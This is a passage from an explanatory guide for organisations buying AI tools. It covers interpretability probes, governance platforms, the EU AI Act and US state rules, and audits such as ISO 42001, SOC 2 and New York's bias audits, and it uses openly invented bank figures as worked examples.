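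The essay spread widely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. But Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far,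 that the work is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's objection and the 90% figure could both be right. Knowing each neuron's main job does not explain what the neurons do together, just as knowing what each word in a long contract means does not tell a reader what the contract requires. Later measurements suggest that larger models take more work to interpret. Goodfire's technical follow-up found that one model could keep only the most active 7.8% of certain neurons for each token with little loss of accuracy. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but many more in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many per token as the smallest.

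*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work from an Anthropic fellowship, gives buyers more useful evidence. Without using labelled examples, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If Cammarata is right, detectors for rare failures may become cheaper to set up, since a company may have few examples of those failures. A buyer with several hundred labelled examples has little reason to prefer neurons to a trained classifier.

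### What a deployer can do without the weights

A company that rents a closed model can't use most of what Goodfire sells, though a sidecar model solves part of this problem. It can detect a property of the text, such as the presence of a phone number, whichever model or person wrote it. But Rakuten's probes read the activity of its sidecar, Llama, and not the main model's, so they can't show how the main model arrived at an answer or whether its activity contained signs of a guess. A company renting a closed model also can't steer it or give it targeted training unless the developer offers these as services.

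The recent research on neurons does not remove this obstacle. It uses open models, and testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the frontier developers knows whether the same techniques work on their private architectures, though testingthewaters expects some of them to. A deployer may already benefit from probes that its supplier runs, but it can't apply them to its own fee schedule. To do that, it would have to host an open model, which makes sense only if that model does the job well enough.

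### A test with one property and four candidates

Northmere Bank, the invented bank from earlier, wants to remove personal details from customers' messages before sending them to a rented model. A vendor offers an SAE probe on a sidecar. The figures in this example are also invented.

The bank first writes a definition of the one property it wants to detect, including details such as whether a first name counts without a surname. Two employees then label the same 300 messages. If they often disagree, the bank improves the definition before testing anything.

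It then sets aside a random sample of 4,000 real messages from a month that nobody has used for training, and does not show them to the vendor. Labelling them takes about 17 hours at 15 seconds each. Because the sample is random, the base rate matches real use, and 200 of the messages (5%) contain personal details. The test should use real messages because Rakuten found that some classifiers that did well on artificial data did not do well on real data.

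The bank tests the vendor's probe against a plain probe on the same sidecar, an LLM judge and a small fine-tuned model. It gives each the same training examples and a reasonable amount of effort, because a judge with a careless prompt is easy to beat. It fixes each threshold before the test. It also has to run the judge on its own servers, because sending the messages to an outside model would cause the leak it wants to prevent.

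The chatbot receives 300,000 messages a month, of which 15,000 contain personal details. The bank estimates that a missed message costs £2 on average. A wrong flag costs 20p, because the chatbot loses information it needs and some customers have to ask again.

| Candidate | Missed, of 200 | Wrongly flagged, of 3,800 | Set-up cost | Monthly running cost | First-year cost, including errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
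| Vendor's SAE probe | 8 | 38 | £30,000 | £4,000 | £99,240 |
| Plain probe | 14 | 57 | £10,000 | £600 | £52,660 |
| LLM judge | 6 | 38 | £3,000 | £3,000 | £56,640 |
| Fine-tuned model | 10 | 38 | £15,000 | £500 | £45,840 |

The fine-tuned model is the cheapest, although the vendor's probe missed two fewer messages out of 200. That difference could easily be chance. Even if it is real, the probe would prevent only 150 more misses a month, worth £300, and it costs £3,500 a month more to run.

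The ranking depends heavily on the cost of a miss. If each miss cost £20 instead of £2, the LLM judge would become the cheapest option, at £153,840 for the first year, because it misses the fewest messages. The bank should therefore agree on this cost before it sees the results, because people who favour one product may otherwise be tempted to choose a figure that suits it.

The cost comparison also depends on how many properties the bank wants to detect. Suppose it wants to detect five, and each extra probe costs £3,000 to build. Leaving errors aside, the first-year cost would be £105,000 for five fine-tuned models, £90,000 for the vendor's probes and £29,200 for plain probes. Needing many detectors is a good reason to use probes, but the vendor still has to show that its probes are better than plain ones by enough to justify the extra cost.

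A developer buying help with training wants a better model rather than a detector, so it needs a different test. It could train one version of the model with the vendor's method and another after deleting the examples an LLM judge marks as harmful, then compare the two on the target behaviour and on ordinary tasks. Balsam says that in Goodfire's experiments, filtering the data and adjusting the training reward had roughly the same benefits and side effects. The vendor's advantage would then have to come from finding bad examples the judge misses, like the fan fiction about the pond.

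## Buying software for AI governance and compliance

Governance platforms gather some evidence of compliance automatically, but they still get much of their information from forms that employees fill in, so a wrong answer can end up in the final report. No platform can guarantee that a system meets the EU's requirements, because most of the technical standards that would define those requirements in detail are still drafts. Saving time and catching mistakes are better reasons to pay for a platform, and a buyer can measure both in a trial.

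### One hiring tool, from inventory to report

Suppose Northmere Bank, the invented bank from earlier, rents a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and ranks them. The bank recruits for offices in Dublin, Denver and Chicago and wants to put the tool on a governance platform.

The work begins with an entry in the inventory. Yang and colleagues list the common fields as the system's name, purpose, owner, model, data sources and deployment status. An employee enters most of this information. Some platforms, including Holistic AI's, also search for AI that staff use without approval, for instance by checking cloud accounts or code. This search could easily miss the ranking tool if it is a new feature in recruitment software the bank already uses, since there may be no new account or code to find.

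The platform then classifies the system's risk by applying fixed rules to the form, such as marking any system used for recruitment as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The result depends on how the user describes the system, so a recruiter who enters "document management" instead of "ranking applicants" may get a low-risk label for the same tool. Careful users can also disagree, because the Act exempts some systems in its high-risk areas, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in June, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). Northmere's tool is unlikely to qualify for the exemption, which does not cover systems that profile people.

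The platform then maps the system to rules, usually by opening a questionnaire for each law that seems to apply. The customer should check which laws the platform supports. In Yang and colleagues' table, the Colorado law that Credo AI supports is SB 21-169, which concerns insurers, not hiring. Vanta offers more than 35 sets of rules, but the examples in the table are about information security and health data.

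For each requirement, the platform suggests controls, which are measures that reduce a risk or satisfy a rule. For example, a control might require a recruiter to review every application the tool ranks in the bottom half. The platform can assign this control to a named person and send reminders, but it can't determine whether the control makes sense for a team that receives 3,000 applications a month.

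Platforms differ most in how they collect evidence. OneTrust and Vanta connect to a company's technical systems and can check some things without anyone filling in a form. These connections need source code or data from a running system, and the supplier of a rented tool has both. Northmere would probably upload the supplier's test report, and the platform would record that the file exists. Someone at the bank would still have to read the report to find out whether the supplier tested the current version.

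The bank can automatically monitor a model that it runs itself. IBM's watsonx.governance, for example, can test a model repeatedly and raise an alert when a result passes a limit that the customer chose. To monitor the rented tool for bias, Northmere would need every score from the supplier. It would also need to know applicants' sex or ethnicity, which many decline to give. Without this data, the software may do no more than send a yearly reminder to fill in the form again.

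Finally, the platform produces a report, which might show that 46 of 50 controls, or 92%, are complete. The four missing controls could be minor policies, or one of them could be the bias test. A control may also be marked complete only because its owner ticked a box. The reader needs a list of what is missing and, for each completed control, whether the software checked it or an employee declared it complete.

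### What the platforms cost

Yang and colleagues collected these details for four of the products. They did not cover Holistic AI.

| Product | Main parts | Published price |
|---|---|---|
| Credo AI | Inventory, risk assessment, compliance questionnaires | None |
| IBM watsonx.governance | Inventory, risk assessment, model tests | $36,000 a year for 5 uses of AI, 25 users and 12,000 evaluations |
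| OneTrust | Inventory, risk assessment, model tests, compliance checks | $827 to $2,275 a month, depending on the rules covered |
| Vanta | Inventory, risk assessment, compliance checks | From $14,000 a year |

These prices are hard to compare because they use different units. IBM's is $7,200 per use of AI if the customer fills all five places, and more if it fills fewer. None of the prices includes staff time. If an hour of a compliance officer's time costs $60, OneTrust's lowest price would pay for about 165 hours a year, or just over three hours a week. That is probably more time than a bank with six AI systems would need to track them in a spreadsheet, but it would be too little for a bank with 300.

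The bank may also own suitable software already. Gartner forecasts that large companies will use an average of ten products for governance, risk and compliance by 2028, up from eight in 2025. It argues that traditional products cannot handle risks specific to AI, such as bias and real-time automated decisions. This is a reasonable argument for buying automated monitoring, but most existing products can hold an inventory and a set of questionnaires.

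### The EU AI Act and its new dates

For the Dublin office, the most important law is the EU AI Act. It bans some uses of AI and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. The company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must manage the risks, check the quality of the data and write technical documentation. It must also design the system to keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. For a hiring tool, the provider then assesses whether the system complies, with no outside body involved.

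A deployer such as Northmere has fewer duties than a provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor its operation, keep the logs it controls and tell applicants that the tool is being used. A platform that gives Northmere the questionnaire meant for providers will create a lot of unnecessary work and may leave out duties that do apply.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. EU legislators adopted the Omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Its official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation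 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market before the new date of 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. Suppliers often change their AI products, so Northmere should record which version it uses and when the supplier alters it, which a platform can do well.

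Under the Omnibus, a provider that relies on an exemption from the high-risk label must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, although the form is now simpler. According to Cooley, the Commission had proposed dropping the registration, but the legislators refused. The Omnibus also left the existing bans and the rules for general-purpose models in place and added some new bans. The duty to mark AI-made content has its own timetable.

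Sales material may not reflect any of this. *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* (Asplund, 2026), an investors' note on Vanta from April, describes AI governance as the company's next big market, partly because the Act would take full effect in August 2026. Cooley advises companies to keep preparing, which is sensible for a bank that doesn't yet know what AI it uses. But Northmere has almost a year, so it can run a proper trial and doesn't need to accept a three-year contract to meet a deadline.

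### American rules

The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and divides managing AI risk into four functions. For a hiring tool, "govern" includes deciding who is responsible for it, and "map" means describing whom it affects and how it could fail. "Measure" includes comparing its scores for different groups of applicants, and "manage" means acting on the results, if necessary by withdrawing the tool. The framework has no pass mark, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. A platform's claim that a system is "aligned with NIST" therefore usually means that the customer answered a set of questions about the system.

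State laws are binding but cover less than many sales presentations suggest. An Illinois law, in force since 1 January 2026 according to AI Law Tracker, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell people that they use it. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools. Colorado's law and California's rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

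Colorado shows how quickly a platform's library of rules can go out of date. In May the state repealed its AI Act before it took effect and passed a narrower law, SB 26-189. A legal challenge from the AI company xAI could still delay that law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law has no annual impact assessments and no general duty of care, but companies must still disclose their use of AI and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. AI Law Tracker still lists the repealed act under its old number, but with the new law's starting date. A platform with the same mistake would lead Northmere to write impact assessments that Colorado does not require.

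According to the law firm Proskauer, the new law covers applicants who live in Colorado and anyone a company evaluates for an opportunity there, so it will apply to the Denver office. Rules the state adopted in November make human review harder to document, because the state presumes that a score materially influenced a decision if the recruiter saw it before or during that decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) says that an employer who disagrees will need evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had and whether they had the authority to overrule the tool.

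A form marked "human review: yes" proves none of this. A platform connected to the recruitment software could record how long recruiters spent on each application and how often they departed from the ranking. But these records might not help the bank. If recruiters followed the tool in 498 of 500 decisions, the state would have good evidence that the score mattered.

Neither the platform nor the tool's supplier takes over the bank's legal responsibility. Courts have let claims against vendors of hiring software proceed, including one against Workday, but the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb said in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) that this does not relieve the employer of responsibility.

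### Why a platform can't guarantee conformity

The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but does not specify how accurate a tool that ranks applicants has to be. Harmonised standards are meant to supply such details. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them, and the European Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal if it finds that they reflect the law. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Authorities then presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. Companies may choose another method, but then they have to show that it is good enough.

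EN 18286, on quality management, is the only standard for the Act that has reached this stage. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces that it "changes everything". A provider can have an excellent procedure for testing its hiring tool and still sell a tool that does badly on the test.

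Standards for the AI system itself were still drafts in July. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, lists standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and the quality of datasets. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard, and its *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 for the logging standard. EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about three months after it was adopted. If the logging standard is published on schedule and takes as long to reach the Official Journal, companies will have about three months to apply it before the duties begin.

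Until then, an automated check against the Act depends on somebody's interpretation of it. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which is unusually open about this, turns the Act's technical requirements into 43 criteria that software can check and tries them on two AI systems. It describes a "failure" as a gap relative to its own interpretation, acknowledges that reasonable disagreement is inevitable, and publishes its thresholds so that others can object to them. Northmere should ask vendors for their thresholds too, because without them the bank can't check the legal interpretation it is relying on.

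Some requirements also lack a test. COMPL-AI, a free project by two research institutes and the company LatticeFlow AI, divides the Act into 18 technical requirements but connects only 12 of them to public benchmarks, according to *VERA* (2026), a paper on a dashboard for such results. COMPL-AI's makers state that it is not official auditing software for legal compliance. In Vanta's pitch, Asplund calls ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, the new standard certificate for AI companies. But it is not the standard that the Commission listed, so following it does not give a presumption of conformity.

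### Gartner's "3.4 times"

Vendors are most likely to quote a figure from a Gartner survey of 360 organisations in the second quarter of 2025. Organisations that had deployed an AI governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve "high effectiveness" in AI governance. In its announcement, Gartner does not define high effectiveness or explain who judged it.

Even if the figure is accurate, platforms may not be the cause. Effective governance may lead to the purchase, because an organisation whose governance already works knows what AI it has and has someone with the time to choose and run a platform. The invented figures below show that this could explain the whole result. In them, half of the organisations with a well-staffed governance team are highly effective, compared with 5% of the others, and a platform makes no difference to either group.

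| Highly effective organisations | With a platform | Without a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed team | 50 of 100 | 20 of 40 |
| No such team | 1 of 20 | 10 of 200 |
| All | 51 of 120 (42.5%) | 30 of 240 (12.5%) |

Organisations with a platform could be 3.4 times more likely to be highly effective even if the platform did nothing. This could happen if well-staffed teams were more effective anyway, and most of them bought a platform while few other teams did. Gartner has not published the data that would show whether this happened in its survey. Platforms may well help, but the survey is weak evidence that they do.

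A better study would compare organisations with similar staff and budgets, or give a platform to randomly chosen departments a year before the rest. It would also measure something an outsider can check, such as the number of AI systems missing from the inventory. Gartner's claim that effective governance technology could cut regulatory expenses by 20% is a projection, so it does not belong in a business case as an expected saving.

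### Measures that don't fit the system

A platform can also do harm by recommending the wrong test. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the non-profit World Privacy Forum, reviewed 18 AI governance tools from around the world. It found that some tools used measures unsuited to their purpose, and warned that such tools can create a false sense of confidence. According to VentureBeat, 38% of the tools included "faulty fixes". The review covered guidance, questionnaires and software published by governments and international bodies, so the percentage does not apply to commercial platforms. But companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Google had developed or distributed some of the methods, and commercial platforms can easily adopt them.

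The four-fifths rule illustrates the problem for a hiring tool. American regulators use it as a rough check for discrimination, and look more closely if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply to Northmere, and recruiters interview the 60 applicants with the highest scores, 44 men and 16 women. The selection rates are 22% and 16%, so the ratio is 73% and the tool fails. If the platform instead applies the rule to the top 120, with 82 men and 38 women, the ratio is 93% and the same ranking passes.

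The bank has to make sure the platform tests the cut-off its recruiters use. The result would also mean less in Dublin, because EU law has no fixed threshold of this kind. A pass does not show that the scores predict who will do the job well. A vendor should be able to explain why each measure suits this tool in this country, and what the measure leaves out.

### Language models as compliance checkers

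Newer products use a language model to read a system's documentation and judge whether it complies. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. A language model wrote 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including hiring tools, and the researchers steered about two-thirds of the extracts towards breaking the EU AI Act. Three people with legal training scored each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply. Ten language models then did the same.

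The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 extracts. Its agreement score was 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The weakest, o3 mini, scored 0.624. It rated compliance higher than the experts did in 54% of cases and lower in under 2%, and overrating is the more dangerous error. Instructing another model to be "harsh" made it less lenient but also less accurate overall.

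These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better, but even a perfect model would face two limits. The experts agreed with each other only moderately (0.651 on a different scale), and one extract about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5, so some cases have no settled answer to match. More importantly, the models were given only documents. If a supplier's file describes a monthly bias test that nobody carries out, a model that reads the file correctly will still approve it.

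Yang and colleagues built their own checker, which compares a description of an AI system with five sets of rules in under two minutes for about $3. Its violation scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.63, and a dozen practitioners found its reports easy to understand. Two of the five sets of rules are no use to buyers today, because Canada's AI bill never became law and Colorado repealed its act a month after the study appeared.

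By some estimates, a human assessment under the AI Act can cost up to €7,500 per system, so a $3 check is worth having as a first draft. Northmere could run it on every file, then send a lawyer the doubtful ones and a random sample of the approved ones. The sample is necessary because most of a lenient checker's mistakes will be among the files it approves.

### Three faults to plant before buying

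Northmere can learn more from a four-week trial with deliberately planted faults than from a vendor's demonstration. A colleague who isn't running the trial should plant the faults, using invented applicants, and keep a sealed list of them. The bank can tell the vendor that it will plant faults, but not where they are.

The first fault is an unregistered system. The colleague sets up three: a script that sends CVs to a rented language model, an employee's account with an outside chatbot service, and a ranking feature switched on inside the existing recruitment software. The bank records which ones the platform finds, how long it takes and which connections it needs. It would not be surprising if a product that searches code found the script but missed the ranking feature. The bank would then know to ask its software suppliers about new AI features every quarter.

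For the second fault, the colleague registers the applicant-ranking tool as "document management, low risk" and attaches the supplier's brochure, which describes how the tool scores candidates. A platform that only applies rules to the form will accept this, but a better one will flag that the brochure contradicts the form. The colleague should also register a harmless system correctly, such as one that books interview rooms, because a platform that marks everything as high-risk would pass the main test without being useful.

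The third is a failed control. The bank sets a rule that the ratio of selection rates must stay above 80%. The colleague then uploads a test report with a ratio of 62% and marks the control as complete. The colleague also switches off logging on a system that the bank runs itself. The platform should change the status of both controls and alert the person responsible. If the dashboard still shows them as complete a week later, its reports can't be trusted for any control that depends on uploaded files or on the platform's connection to that system.

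The bank should also test whether the compliance officer who maintains its current spreadsheet can find the same three faults. If the officer finds the misclassified tool by reading the brochure and the platform misses it, Northmere may be better off spending the subscription fee on more of the officer's time.

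## Commissioning an audit or a certificate

Northmere's compliance officer may find faults that software misses, but a client or regulator may want an audit by someone who doesn't work for the bank. How much an outside audit proves depends on what the auditor tested and on who chose and paid the auditor. Two of the best-known products, ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, cover how a company manages its AI and protects its data, so neither shows that a model behaves safely.

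### From criteria to publication

Suppose a corporate client won't let its staff use Northmere's chatbot until an outsider has checked the fees it quotes. The audit first needs criteria specific enough to test. An auditor can check whether the chatbot quotes a wrong fee in fewer than one of every 200 conversations about fees, but "the chatbot is accurate" is too vague to audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) borrows this approach from financial auditing, where the criteria exist before the audit begins. If no published standard has a suitable criterion, the client should help to write one, because Northmere has a reason to pick a figure that its chatbot already meets.

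The scope then fixes which version of the chatbot, which price list and which months the audit covers. It also determines whether the auditor examines results, how the bank built and runs the system, or both. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) recommends both, because either alone gives an incomplete picture. The paper takes it as widely accepted that good processes lead to good results, and doesn't try to prove it.

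The auditor needs to understand AI systems and must have had no part in building or selling the one being audited. This rules out a consultancy that wrote the chatbot's instructions, because it would be assessing its own work.

The auditor might ask for transcripts, the price list, a record of changes and access to the chatbot. Kim and colleagues' method adds interviews with everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each. The auditor should choose which transcripts to sample, since Northmere could otherwise leave out the embarrassing ones.

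An auditor may need to read hundreds of conversations to show that a chatbot rarely quotes a wrong fee. If the auditor reads 60 at random and finds no wrong fee, the true error rate could still be almost 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting a claim of fewer than one error in 200 takes about 600 error-free conversations, or 30 hours of reading at three minutes each. A chatbot that errs once in 500 conversations would meet that claim, but would still make at least one mistake in a sample of 600 about 70% of the time. The parties should therefore agree beforehand on a larger sample, or on what happens if the auditor finds one error.

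The auditor then gives an opinion, for which accountants have fixed terms. An unqualified opinion means the company met the criteria in all important respects, and a qualified opinion means it did so apart from a stated exception. An adverse opinion means it did not meet them, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to decide. AI auditors have no agreed terms, so the contract should define the possible outcomes.

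The last step is publication, and the parties should agree on the terms before anyone knows the result. If Northmere can withhold a bad report and hire another auditor, the client will see only the good one. If each auditor independently has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a faulty chatbot, trying three auditors gives a 49% chance of at least one pass.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 examine

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to control its AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation may leave some out if it explains why. An outside certifying body first reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and checks records to see whether people follow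 the documented policies and procedures. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check every year.

The standard sets no maximum error rate. Northmere could hold a certificate while its chatbot misquoted one fee in 20, provided Northmere had assessed the risk, decided to accept it for now and recorded the reasons. Sensiba, an audit firm, describes ISO 42001 as assurance of "high-level AI governance" and offers a separate certificate for the security of AI agents. The distinction is correct, although Sensiba profits if customers buy both.

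A SOC 2 report is the usual way for an American technology company to show business customers that it looks after their data. A certified public accountant (CPA) examines the company's controls under standards from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). The controls can concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Only security is compulsory. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Either report gives an accountant's opinion on one company's controls, and Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* stresses that this is not a certification.

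SOC 2 is still useful to a buyer of AI. If Northmere sends customers' messages to an outside model, a good Type II report is evidence that the supplier restricts access to those messages and removes the accounts of staff who leave. Northmere can learn little from it about the answers the model gives. Even the "processing integrity" category, which many companies don't include, covers only whether a system processes data completely and accurately for its stated purpose.

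The AICPA has proposed adding AI to the criteria. The draft covers model monitoring, manipulation through prompts, poisoned training data and the risks of automated decisions, among other subjects. It adds these as "points of focus", which guide an auditor's judgement but are not separate requirements. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the changes, they will apply to work that starts on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them early. A vendor that already claims its SOC 2 report "covers AI" should be able to identify the controls it means.

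The AICPA and a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, are also developing a certificate for AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The certificate is in a pilot phase, and Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 does require a test of what an AI system produces. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

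The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. Suppose Northmere opens a New York office, and 400 men and 200 women apply. The bank uses the tool to pick 160 men and 60 women for interview. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants in place of the selection rate. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability.

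The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.75 may keep using the tool as long as it publishes the figure. Publishing it carries a legal risk, though, because 0.75 is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, and a rejected applicant could cite it in a discrimination claim under other laws.

A good ratio may also hide a problem at one employer. The city's rules let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, provided that it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If a large retailer selects 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, while a small bank selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the bank's own ratio is 0.50 but the pooled ratio is 0.95.

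Auditors also have a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let them decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out data from certain periods if it discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell software for these audits, list the reliability of the data and the groups it includes among the problems they met.

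Few employers have posted audit reports or notices telling applicants about a tool. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only if a tool's output "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says it gives the score and the interview equal weight is not covered. Other employers may not use such a tool. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell these employers from one that is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

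Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but the published audits are poor evidence about hiring tools in general, because an employer with a bad result can drop the tool, or decide that the law doesn't cover it, and not publish the audit.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit, published in December 2025, called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's checks. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's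 staff found 17 possible cases at the same companies. These are described only as possible because of the same uncertainty about whom the law covers. The Comptroller's summary, reproduced by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

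An employer that wants to know whether its tool is biased can go beyond what the law requires by asking the auditor for a ratio calculated from its own applicants at the cut-off its recruiters use, and for the number of people in each group. Group sizes matter because, if only 20 women apply, selecting one more or one fewer changes their selection rate by five percentage points.

### The allegations against Delve

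Delve, a San Francisco startup, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of its customers accused Delve of faking them. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, analysed hundreds of reports that had leaked through a spreadsheet and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports.

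That finding is weaker than it sounds, since auditors routinely reuse standard wording. Two others are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because none had occurred, and the sentence was missing the same word in every report. DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the test results and the auditor's conclusion before the customer had filled in its company description, though an auditor can't honestly reach a conclusion about a company without knowing what it does.

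DeepDelver also alleges that the software supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that audit firms approved the results without real checks.

Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions and that the allegedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. It also says that customers can choose their own auditors. Its chief executive had earlier described the leaked files as drafts. If they were drafts, auditors could have changed the conclusions before signing. Only comparing the files with the final reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether they did.

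Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, has since parted ways with it and removed it from its directory, according to Infinity Compliance. Investors can leave to protect their reputation, so this does not show that the allegations are true. No court seems to have ruled on the allegations.

In May 2026, the AICPA told the accountants who review other firms' work to look for SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures. It treats such work as "nonconforming", meaning that it breaks professional standards in important respects, as Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains. The article does not name Delve or judge its reports. CPAs had already warned in February that promises of faster and cheaper reports were threatening the service's credibility, according to Journal of Accountancy's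 *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*.

The case concerned security and privacy documents, not AI certificates, so it doesn't show how many AI certificates are unreliable. But the same commercial arrangement could easily recur with governance platforms: one company prepares the evidence, recommends the auditor and sells the whole process as a package to customers who mostly want a document quickly. DeepDelver's employer paid $6,000, after a first offer of $15,000, and the price included a second certificate and a 200-hour security test that, by DeepDelver's account, never took place.

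DeepDelver's account also suggests that scrutiny from some customers makes a difference. Many large customers ticked a box without opening the report, but others asked for the security test itself. The company couldn't produce it and lost several deals as a result.

### When the audited company pays

The company being audited usually pays the auditor and decides whether to hire it again, so a strict auditor can lose customers to a lenient one even if nobody asks for a false report. The people who rely on the report would prefer a strict auditor, but they don't pay for the audit. A partnership with a software vendor adds another conflict of interest, because an auditor that gets most of its work through one platform risks losing that work if it rejects the platform's evidence. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns CPAs about contracts that give such a vendor influence over their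 judgement, their income or their access to evidence.

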